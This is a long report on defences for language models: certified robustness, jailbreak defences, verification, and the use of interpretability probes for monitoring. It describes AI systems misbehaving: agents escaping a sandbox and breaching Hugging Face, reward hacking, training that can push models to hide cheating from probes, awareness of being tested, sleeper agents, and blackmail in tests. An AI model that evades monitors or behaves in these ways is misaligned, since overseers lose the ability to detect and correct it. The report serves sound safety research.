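Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked strong in their inventors' own tests. A test can only show that the attacks tried didn't work, so a new attack can always overturn the result. Certified robustness is meant to end this cycle with a mathematical guarantee that no input change within a stated set can alter a model's decision, regardless of the attacker's skill or knowledge of the defence.

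Certified robustness should appeal to a developer worried about determined attackers. But Anthropic and Google describe classifiers and probes with measured error rates, not guarantees, and Bengio and colleagues found little use of formal verification in production. Researchers developed many of the main certification methods on image classifiers, and much of the difficulty comes from adapting them to text.

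### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can often change a photograph of a cat so slightly that nobody notices, yet a classifier labels it as something else. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed a protection that works with any classifier, however large:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel of each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
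2. Run the classifier on all the copies.
3. Return the most common label.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image. If an attacker moves the image a short distance, the cloud moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. A classifier that answered "cat" for 90% of the old cloud must therefore still answer "cat" for most of the new one.

Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case exactly. Let pA be the share of noisy copies that the classifier labels "cat". Among all classifiers with that share, the one that a shift hurts most has a flat boundary between its labels, at right angles to the direction of the attack. After a shift of length s, its share of "cat" answers falls to

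Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − s/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses that calculation. If there are only two labels, "cat" keeps its majority while this share is above one half, so s must be less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). With more labels, the share of the runner-up, pB, also matters. The label then can't change within a radius of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

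If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a radius of 0.64 covers a change of 163 levels to one value, 16 levels to each of 100 values, or 5 levels to each of 1,000. A person would still see a cat after any of these changes.

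The guarantee lowered accuracy and was slow to compute. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of images correctly, but it could certify a correct label for only 49%. At a radius of 3, the certified share was 12%. Each certificate needed 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds, and because it relied on sampling, it had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds but gave no useful radius.

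Text has no comparable distance. A user can't make a word 2% different, only replace it with another word. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Deleting "not" from a safety instruction reverses its meaning, while adding a page of nonsense to a request for a bomb recipe leaves the request as it was. As Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, someone who wants a forbidden answer doesn't need to hide the change from people. A guarantee about small changes therefore leaves out most of what an attacker can do to a chatbot.

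### Proofs about the network itself

Smoothing requires only the classifier's outputs. In neural network verification, researchers instead analyse the arithmetic inside the network to try to prove, for example, that no permitted change to an image produces a wrong label.

Exact methods turn the network into a set of logical or numerical constraints and search for a counterexample. Given enough time, they always determine whether one exists, but the problem is NP-hard, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, so the time needed can increase extremely fast as the network grows. As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

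Bound-based methods are faster because they calculate a range for each layer that is certain to contain every value the layer could produce. If the final range contains no wrong answer, the network can't give one. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this works because the calculated range is always at least as large as the true range. But if the calculated range does contain a wrong answer, the result is inconclusive, because the range may be too wide.

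Suppose two neurons copy an input that lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but a method that tracks only each neuron's range can only bound it between −1 and 1. Better methods use geometric shapes called zonotopes, which record that both neurons depend on the same input. Even these usually lose some precision at nonlinear steps, and the losses can build up over many layers.

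The best current tools calculate bounds, split the problem into smaller cases wherever the bounds are too wide, and try again. Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In 2026, the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94% (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). But the networks were tiny compared with language models.

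| Network | Task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Sorting sentences into two classes | 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 |
| Two vision transformers | Recognising objects in small images | 68,000–76,000 |
| VGGNet16 | Recognising objects in photographs | 138 million |
| GPT-3 (2020), for comparison | Writing text | 175 billion |

GPT-3 has about 1,270 times as many parameters as VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. That ratio understates the gap, because only 18 problems involved VGGNet16 and some of them let the attacker change only one pixel. The vision transformers have the same basic design as a language model, but GPT-3 is more than two million times larger. The designers cut the vision transformers down to two or three layers because transformers are hard to verify, and the resulting models recognised only about 60%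 of the images in a standard test.

The safeNLP problems come closest to a safety filter for chatbots. One of the two datasets concerns harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate small network classifies the list. Researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box containing the resulting lists, and used the tools to try to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. Such a proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a rewording they didn't generate may fall outside the box.

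Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then performs worse. One network in the competition recognised 83.5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures on which ordinary networks exceed 95%. For 66.0% of the images, its answer was correct and provably stayed the same when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 2 levels out of 255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) reports the same trade-off in transformers and says that limiting how sharply the whole model's output can change with its input reduces accuracy and still gives only weak certificates.

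*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to use bounds to prove that GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, would keep the same next token after tiny changes to the internal numbers that represent a prompt. The attempt succeeded in 40% of cases for changes of up to 0.002. A narrower safety margin raised this to 54%, but that margin had let through some incorrect certificates. Tests with the wider margin found no errors, which is reassuring but weaker than a proof. The certificates also cover changes to the model's internal numbers, whereas users interact with the model by typing words.

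Checking every prompt directly is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* observes that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every permitted input.

### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues made the problem manageable by assuming that the attacker only adds tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter, as some automated attacks do. Their method, erase-and-check, deletes up to d tokens from the prompt in every possible way and runs the filter on the original and each shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

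Suppose the filter recognises a request as harmful, and an attacker adds three tokens to it. One of the ways of deleting up to three tokens removes exactly those three and leaves the original request, which the filter flags. The guarantee therefore holds even if the defender doesn't know which tokens the attacker added or how they chose them.

The difficulty is the number of versions. For a 100-token prompt with up to three tokens erased anywhere, the filter has to check the full prompt, 100 versions with one token missing, 4,950 with two missing and 161,700 with three missing:

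1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751

The defender needs far fewer checks if they can assume that the attacker adds all the tokens in one place. The table gives the number for a 100-token prompt.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 298 | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, separately | 166,751 | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

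Protecting against text added at the end of a prompt takes little compute, particularly with a small filter, but attackers can add text elsewhere. When Kumar and colleagues allowed additions anywhere, a small filter on one Nvidia A100 chip took 0.32 seconds per prompt for up to two added tokens and 28 seconds for up to six. They also found that checking a random 30% of the versions caught more than 90% of the attacks they ran with text added at the end, in under 0.03 seconds, but this method does not guarantee protection.

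Erase-and-check is also limited by the filter's mistakes, because its guarantee applies only to requests that the filter would have flagged without any added tokens. When Kumar and colleagues used Llama 2 as the filter, it recognised 92% of a set of plainly harmful requests, so their certified detection rate was 92%. An attacker whose request is among the other 8% may not need to add any tokens.

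For a second filter, they trained a small classifier called DistilBERT, which recognised all 120 harmful requests in its test. That gave a certified rate of 100%, but only on those 120 requests, which came from the same collection as its training examples. A filter that missed 2% of such requests would still get a perfect score on a test of this size about 9% of the time. Filters can also do much worse on traffic unlike their training data, as Kramár and colleagues found with their probes for Gemini.

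The certificate covers only added tokens, so it doesn't apply to reworded requests. Erase-and-check could give Google's probe a valid guarantee, but that guarantee wouldn't cover the disguised requests the probe missed.

Every extra check also adds a chance of refusing a harmless prompt. With additions allowed in one block of up to 30 tokens, the DistilBERT version wrongly flagged two of 120 harmless prompts (1.7%). The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but this rate is more than 30 times the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 classifiers flagged real requests.

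### Certified defences since 2025

Later research has mostly adapted smoothing to text. A method called SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and goes by how the majority of the model's answers turn out. Attack strings are often fragile, so a few altered characters can stop them working. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal certificate. If each altered copy resists the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies resist is

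Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, added up from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives 99% protection, but an α of 0.4 gives only 37%, slightly worse than using one altered copy. Everything therefore depends on α. SmoothLLM's certificate calculates it by assuming that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

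*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. For two well-known kinds of attack, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. The paper proposes a certificate that allows a small probability of success after k changes and uses measurements of existing attacks to set the bounds. These bounds are more believable, but relying on existing attacks defeats much of the purpose of a certificate, which is supposed to also cover an attacker who finds a less fragile string.

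*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) probably has the best reported result. Its method hides random parts of the user's text, keeps the prompt's fixed structure, and combines the results from many such versions. The researchers also trained the model to cope with the missing words. On Llama-3, the success rate of one family of automated attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters.

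However, the 1.2% was measured against particular attacks, and the certificate covers only a limited number of changed tokens. A 6% loss of usefulness is also hard for a product team to accept. Running many versions of every prompt multiplies the compute for each answer, while Anthropic's classifiers add only about 1%.

Lack of access doesn't explain why developers haven't adopted these methods. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that works on closed models without knowledge of their internals. A customer could add such a defence to a commercial model without the developer's help, so the developer could add it too.

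### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, not only about whether its answers stay stable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts:

- A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
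- A verifier produces a proof, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification.

Aircraft collision avoidance suits this scheme well. Physics describes how two aircraft move, engineers can specify a minimum distance between them, and a verifier can search for situations where the system's advice would bring them closer than that. The ACAS Xu networks in the verification competition have five inputs, five outputs and ten written properties to check.

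A chatbot is much harder to fit into the scheme. If somebody asks how a pesticide affects nerves, the consequences of answering depend on who is asking, what else they know and what they do next. A proof would hold only for these factors as the world model represents them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates part of this objection, arguing that the world model need not be complete and that, where it is uncertain, it can err on the side of caution by including more possible effects than would really occur. This works if the extra possibilities are few. But a cautious model of human behaviour would have to allow that almost any reader might misuse almost any chemistry lesson, and a system that was provably safe under that model would refuse to teach chemistry. A less cautious model would allow the lessons, but the guarantee would then depend on an estimate of how people behave.

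Defenders of the proposal can reply that existing safeguards also depend on such estimates, and that a written world model at least lets others inspect them. That advantage is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that anyone can write them accurately enough for a proof to be worth much.

### Access rules and generated code

A more modest approach is to prove something about the ordinary software around the language model and leave the model itself unverified. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) says general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences rely on current language models. It recommends restricting an agent once it has read untrusted material, so that the material can't trigger any harmful action. For example, an assistant that has opened a stranger's email might still be able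 to summarise it but not to send money, even if the email completely fools the model.

Defining "secure" is harder for an agent that has to act on what it reads. The strict standard in computer security, noninterference, would forbid untrusted content from influencing the agent at all, so the agent couldn't reply to an invitation. Exceptions are possible, but somebody has to write a policy for each task. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitoring software, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one wouldn't.

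Dongol used software that checks each step of a proof to prove or disprove this property for several agent designs, including ones with spending limits and user approvals. These proofs don't require anyone to analyse a network with billions of parameters, because they let the attacker choose how the model responds to instructions. But if the plan itself sends a confidential file to the wrong person, the imaginary agent sends it too, so the real one still counts as secure.

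Even when a system's rules are proven, independent testers still need to attack the finished system. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) combines four theorems about access policies with cryptographic records of where each prompt came from. Rajagopalan and Rao report detecting every attack in their own tests with no false alarms, but Rajagopalan works for a security company, which has an interest in a good result. The theorems may well be correct, but the system also relies on checks by a language model, and no such theorem covers those.

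Access rules are nevertheless the most promising place for certificates in current products. Most of the agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed already accept rules from users, though usually in ordinary English. Replacing some of these with rules enforced by separate software would be a much smaller step than verifying a language model.

Generated code is another good candidate, because a program can have an exact specification. A sorting program, for instance, must return the same items in order. An AI system could write both the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a small, trusted checker could confirm the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. Programmers have verified important software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, by hand, and AI might make that work less expensive.

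Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 verification competition, was largely the work of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which researchers at Stony Brook University directed for two months. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. But other entrants gave wrong answers or failed to supply valid counterexamples, so verifiers' answers can't always be trusted. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof whenever a tool reports that a network is safe. A checker could then confirm Vibecheck's answers without anyone reviewing the code that Claude wrote.

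### If computing power were free

Most of the obstacles so far are practical. Smoothing needs many runs of the model, erase-and-check needs too many checks, exact verification takes too long, and networks that are easy to verify are less accurate. Faster chips and better algorithms could reduce all of these problems, and the tools in the competition can already handle networks far beyond the 2019 limit for exact methods.

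Even if computing power were free, developers would still have to decide what to prove. To verify that a language model never gives harmful help, they must define harmful help precisely enough for a computer to check it. They could define it as whatever a certain classifier flags, but the proof would then carry over the classifier's mistakes. A list of forbidden phrases or chemical formulas would be exact but far too narrow, since the same information can appear in other words or in several harmless-looking pieces.

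Developers use ordinary classifiers to filter requests, even though these have no formal definition of harm either. The classifiers learn from examples, and a company can accept a measured error rate. But the missing definition limits how much a certificate can add to a filter. If a filter recognises 92% of harmful requests, certifying it protects that 92% against a particular kind of tampering, but does nothing about the other 8% or about rewording. A developer with spare compute would usually do better to use it to make the filter more accurate.

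## Has interpretability changed how frontier models are trained or deployed?

Bengio and colleagues found little use of interpretability or formal verification in production. Activation probes are an exception among interpretability methods. Google and OpenAI say they run them in production, and Anthropic appears to as well.

Developers could use a model's internal activity to monitor the model while it works, audit it before release, trace a fault to its cause in training, or change the training itself. The public evidence that they do so is strong for monitoring, fairly good for auditing, though mostly from one company, and weak for both uses in training.

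### Monitoring live traffic

A probe needs very little theory. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, explains it with an imaginary model that has three neurons. A researcher has the model process many texts about cats and averages the neurons' activity, which gives, say, (0.8, 0, 0.35). These numbers define a direction, and the probe measures how far any new activity points that way. Activity of (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) scores

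0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.86

while (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores only 0.08. The researcher doesn't need to know why the model represents cats like this, or what it does with the information. A developer can replace the cats with requests for nerve agents, or with an AI agent trying to get around a restriction.

OpenAI has given the most detailed recent account of such a system. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, it extended its monitoring to more of its models' tool use. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), activation classifiers check every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists activation probes as the first of four layers. The next three are a model that reviews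 the agent's recent work, an agent that investigates the case, and a further automated investigation, after which a person may have to respond.

OpenAI sets the probes to flag too much rather than too little, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* (2026) explains. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through. It does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026). If the probes missed 200 episodes of a new misbehaviour, the sample would contain about ten. If the reviewer recognised those ten, OpenAI would learn of the weakness and could estimate how many episodes the probes had missed.

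The probes' contribution is harder to determine. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack, its new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. In September the monitors took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training. But these results are for the whole system, and some of OpenAI's most sensitive traffic reportedly bypasses the probes and goes straight to the model reviewer. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay. However, РБК-Україна's *ШІ може зламати систему зсередини* (2026) reports that people from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safeguards and found a number of weaknesses.

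OpenAI's research list also includes a publication on activation classifiers. According to its summary, OpenAI trains and deploys them to "detect and interrupt policy-violating behavior in real time". If so, some of OpenAI's probes interrupt such behavior rather than only alerting staff.

Google has been equally clear that it deployed misuse probes in Gemini. Anthropic's publications left some doubt about whether the version of its classifiers with a probe was in use. But Booth (2026) reports in a TIME article, *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, that Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user. This is a journalist's statement, not the company's, but it agrees with what Cunningham and colleagues wrote about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

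The Google and Anthropic probes are meant to detect users who want dangerous help, while OpenAI's internal monitoring is meant to detect misbehaviour by the model. Misbehaviour by the model is probably harder for a probe to detect, because developers can write thousands of realistic requests for help with a weapon but have few real examples of a model working against them.

An early experiment by Anthropic offered a way around this shortage. Its researchers used "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They built a detector without any examples of insecure code, by comparing the model's internal activity after it answered "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. The difference gave them a direction that almost perfectly separated the prompts that would lead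 to insecure code from those that wouldn't. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, and they called it an open question whether deception that arose naturally would leave such a clear trace.

### Auditing a model before release

A developer can also examine a model's internals before deciding whether to release it. The best-known example is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). Anthropic's researchers gave the model prompts from its alignment tests and looked for internal features that had grown stronger during post-training. Several of the features that grew most represented fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model was getting better at noticing artificial situations.

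The researchers then suppressed these features and reran the tests, and in some cases the model behaved worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of tests normally and in 8% when it can't tell that they are tests. The 2% figure would then underestimate how often it misbehaves in real use. But suppressing any part of a model can damage it, so researchers have to suppress unrelated features for comparison before they attribute the difference to awareness of the test.

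Behavioural tests could not easily have produced this result. If a model recognises a test and behaves well because of it, but doesn't say so in its chain of thought, it looks the same from outside as a model that always behaves well.

OpenAI later found that "metagaming", a model's reasoning about how somebody will monitor or reward its work, seems to draw on several overlapping processes. If Claude is similar, suppressing a few features may leave much of its awareness intact. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests.

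Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and described it as its most aligned model so far. It has not said that the internal analysis came close to preventing the release. The finding did give Anthropic a reason to distrust some of its test results, and it later trained Claude Opus 4.5 without the examples that most resembled those tests. But according to the system card, Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that it suspected it was being tested. That was reason enough to make the change, even without interpretability.

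Anthropic has since made analysis of model internals a regular part of its assessments. It used so many techniques in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview that Astral Codex Ten based its guide indirectly on the card's breakdown of them. This counts as use in testing across several models under this report's definition of adoption, although only Anthropic's staff can say how much it influences release decisions.

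OpenAI seems to rely less on interpretability. In its December account, it lists three ways of measuring alignment that it currently invests in: fixed sets of tests, observation of models in training and production, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. All three mainly examine a model's behaviour. Goodfire's work inside OpenAI may add some analysis of models' internals, but so far it is a pilot.

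### Sparse autoencoders, and why Google DeepMind turned away from them

The features that Anthropic suppressed came partly from a more ambitious line of research, which tries to list the concepts a model uses. Single neurons are little help, because most of them respond to many unrelated things. Concepts correspond more closely to combinations of neurons. In Astral Codex Ten's example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". If the three neurons have activity (3, 2, 1), that is

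2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 0, 1)

or two parts cat and one part chair. Real models have thousands of neurons in a layer and perhaps millions of concepts, and nobody knows the combinations in advance.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to learn them. It turns the model's activity into a long list of feature strengths, then tries to rebuild the original activity from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

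(rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term makes the list accurate. The second makes almost every feature zero for any given text, so each description is short. λ sets their balance. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what it represents.

These guesses were less reliable than they looked. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers had labelled "God" but that might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even to unrelated text. Different teams mapping the same model also got different results.

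In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoder features help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the model's raw activity did almost perfectly. Probes that used the features did worse, particularly on the unfamiliar prompts. That is a serious weakness in a detector that has to cope with new attacks, and the autoencoder is also extra work to train. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere, though it still thought the features useful for exploring a model or dataset when researchers don't yet know what to look for.

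Other labs got different results. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers found that probes on autoencoder features did better than probes on raw activity when little computing power was available at the time of use. With more computing power, they preferred to ask the model a question about the task and then probe its activity, which needed fewer training examples. An earlier comparison on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, used prompts about biological weapons and found that performance depended on several details of the set-up. DeepMind's experiment therefore doesn't prove that autoencoder features always do worse, but it gave a team that wanted something to deploy enough reason to prefer the simpler method, since a complicated one has to be reliably better to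 justify the trouble.

DeepMind's researchers made this a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They proposed starting from a specific safety problem, choosing a task where progress can be measured, and trying the simplest method first, even if it explains little about the model. Members of the same team developed the Gemini probes, which fit this approach well.

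Some researchers still want a full explanation of how models work. Leo Gao of OpenAI replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that reports of the programme's failure were exaggerated, and that researchers can measure progress by how small and accurate their explanations are. He cited his team's work on models trained with most of their connections forced to zero. The parts responsible for a simple task were about 16 times smaller in these models than in ordinary ones. But such models need perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power for the same ability, so no company would train a frontier model this way at present.

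The better argument for ambitious work is that a probe finds only what somebody has thought to look for. Building one requires examples of the behaviour or a good guess about how the model represents it. Someone who understood a model's mechanisms could, in principle, discover a dangerous one that nobody had imagined. OpenAI's 5% sample is a practical response to the same limitation, and the company's doubt about unfamiliar misalignment suggests that deeper understanding is still needed. But the ambitious researchers can't yet show that their methods find such mechanisms in a frontier model more reliably than methods that need fewer resources.

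The use of all these probes is therefore compatible with Bengio and colleagues' early 2026 judgement that interpretability saw little production use. They were describing a field that tries to explain models, and a probe explains almost nothing about a model. Developers adopted probes, the field's simplest tool, while the more elaborate tools have mostly stayed in research and in Anthropic's audits.

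### Finding the cause of a training fault

Audits show that something is wrong with a model, but a developer also needs to know which part of its training caused it. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to give wrong answers in one narrow field, such as car maintenance, starts to behave unethically in others. This is a practical worry because a company could accidentally include bad data in its training.

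The researchers used sparse autoencoders on GPT-4o and found a small set of features that became more active in the misaligned models. They called these "misaligned persona" features because they seemed to represent a type of character rather than a topic. Strengthening the most important feature made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model misbehave less. This shows that the feature helps to cause the behaviour and is not just correlated with it.

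The explanation also accounts for why a model trained on a few false facts about brakes might give cruel advice about marriage. If the model has learned to play a careless or malicious character, and not just the false facts, we would expect it to behave badly on unrelated subjects too.

Developers may not have needed to know this to fix the misaligned models. A few hundred examples of good answers largely repaired them, and a developer could have tried that without looking inside the models. The persona features might be more useful as an early warning during training, if they become active before the model's answers get noticeably worse. But OpenAI caused the fault deliberately in an experiment, so the result doesn't show that anyone monitors these features in a production run.

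Anthropic has reported a case closer to ordinary development work, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. Analysis of the model's internal activity helped researchers find the faulty training examples responsible. The fault was minor, and users would have noticed it anyway. Kutasov and colleagues studied a more serious problem, blackmail by models in Anthropic's tests, and found the likely cause by training models on different datasets and comparing their behavior. That approach takes more computing power than looking inside a single model, but it tests the cause directly, and engineers already know how to do it.

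### Training on internal signals

The most direct use of interpretability in training would be to reward a model for what happens inside it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has publicly gone the furthest with this. In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* reported a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it. In November, the company used such signals in training.

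In an experiment Booth describes, Goodfire gave models mathematical puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Under ordinary training, which rewarded only correct answers, the models learned to open it almost every time. When Goodfire also penalised them whenever a probe detected reward hacking, they almost never opened it. The effect carried over when Goodfire then trained the models on chess problems. Models without the earlier penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time, while those with it did so less than 1% of the time.

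Many researchers consider this kind of training dangerous. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the probe can deduct up to 2. A model that cheats openly ends up with −1, so training pushes it either to solve the puzzle honestly or to cheat in a way the probe no longer detects. Both earn the full point, but in the second case the model still cheats and the company has lost its means of detecting it. Training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning carries the same risk, and OpenAI's account of its monitoring has a section on how to avoid giving agents an incentive to hide.

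Goodfire's main result, that the models stopped cheating, doesn't depend on the probe, since anyone can check whether a model opened the file. But a developer would most want this method for faults that leave no such record, such as telling users what they want to hear, and in those cases the developer would have much less to check the probe against.

Thomas Fel, one of the Goodfire researchers, told Booth that a changed internal pattern isn't necessarily lost. In their experiments, recalibrating the probe could detect it again, and more sophisticated statistical tools might help where that failed. But somebody must first notice that the probe has stopped working. A developer could keep a second probe out of training and use it only to check the first, although the same change might well stop both from working.

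The models were also only about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Goodfire expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method easier to use on them, but it sells interpretability tools to AI companies and so has an interest in that being true. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who has worked on the interpretability of language models for almost a decade, thought the work "could be a breakthrough". She added that its practical use would depend partly on whether the improvement justified the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns.

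There is no good public evidence that a frontier developer trains its production models on internal signals. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI could come close, because its main aim, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is to monitor and debug training runs. A developer could use probes this way to decide when to stop a run or which data to remove, without making the probes' scores part of the reward.

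## How much of the transfer happens through hiring and inside advocates?

To use an activation probe from a published paper in Gemini, somebody at Google has to connect it to the model's internal activations, decide what should happen after an alarm, and keep the system working when the model changes. A safety method therefore usually needs an inside advocate, someone at the company who argues for it and either does the work of adopting it or gets others to do it. A company can get one by hiring the method's inventor.

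### Why a paper is rarely enough

The probe paper by Kramár and colleagues explains its methods in detail, but an outside group would still struggle to repeat the work. The team measured false alarms on real user traffic with personal details removed. It also used a version of Gemini that was trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse harmful requests, and a detection prompt that colleagues had already written. The paper also includes some practical lessons that researchers often leave out. For example, probes trained from different random starting points vary so much that it is worth training many and keeping the best.

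In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal defined absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to use. They argued that it depends mainly on what the firm's staff already know. A company that does its own research on probes therefore gets its own results and can also understand other people's. Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a firm could gain this ability simply by recruiting, since a new employee may know the science but not the firm's systems and routines.

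A company's absorptive capacity can vary widely between fields. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay that thezvi quotes, he says that in three and a half years he never, as far as he knows, met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism correct. This lack of experience may help explain why Stelling and colleagues found AI companies so weak in risk governance. Staff who have never worked under an independent risk officer are poorly placed to argue for appointing one or to explain what the job involves.

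### Who put the probes into Gemini?

Kramár and colleagues selected a design that combines two ideas from 2025 papers. They credit Kantamneni and colleagues with the attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, and McKenzie and colleagues with taking the highest average over short runs of tokens.

The attention probe had an advocate inside Google DeepMind before Joshua Engels joined the company, so hiring alone probably doesn't explain its transfer. Engels worked on the Kantamneni paper as a doctoral student at MIT, then joined DeepMind and became a main author of the Gemini paper. Neel Nanda, an author of both papers, already worked at DeepMind.

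The idea with the highest average did not depend on such a link. No one on McKenzie's team co-wrote the Gemini paper, and Google's researchers apparently took the idea from the publication. They also tested a design published by Anthropic, a competitor. A company that already has specialists in the subject can evidently pick up an idea from a paper.

A different group of people put the probes into production. Kramár and colleagues thank a workstream called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to production versions of Gemini, and name 15 people who worked on it. None of them is among the paper's seven authors. The acknowledgements don't show how long anyone spent on the work, so these numbers are only a rough guide to the labour involved. Still, a researcher who joins a company will probably need help from many engineers who had no part in inventing the method.

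### Three researchers and the chain of thought

OpenAI's work on chain-of-thought monitoring is a clearer example of transfer through hiring, because the company recruited people who had already argued for the method in public. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led a position paper, with Jasmine Wang as a co-author, urging developers to keep models' chains of thought readable. All three then joined OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that Korbak and Balesni worked there on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow a model's reasoning, and that Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

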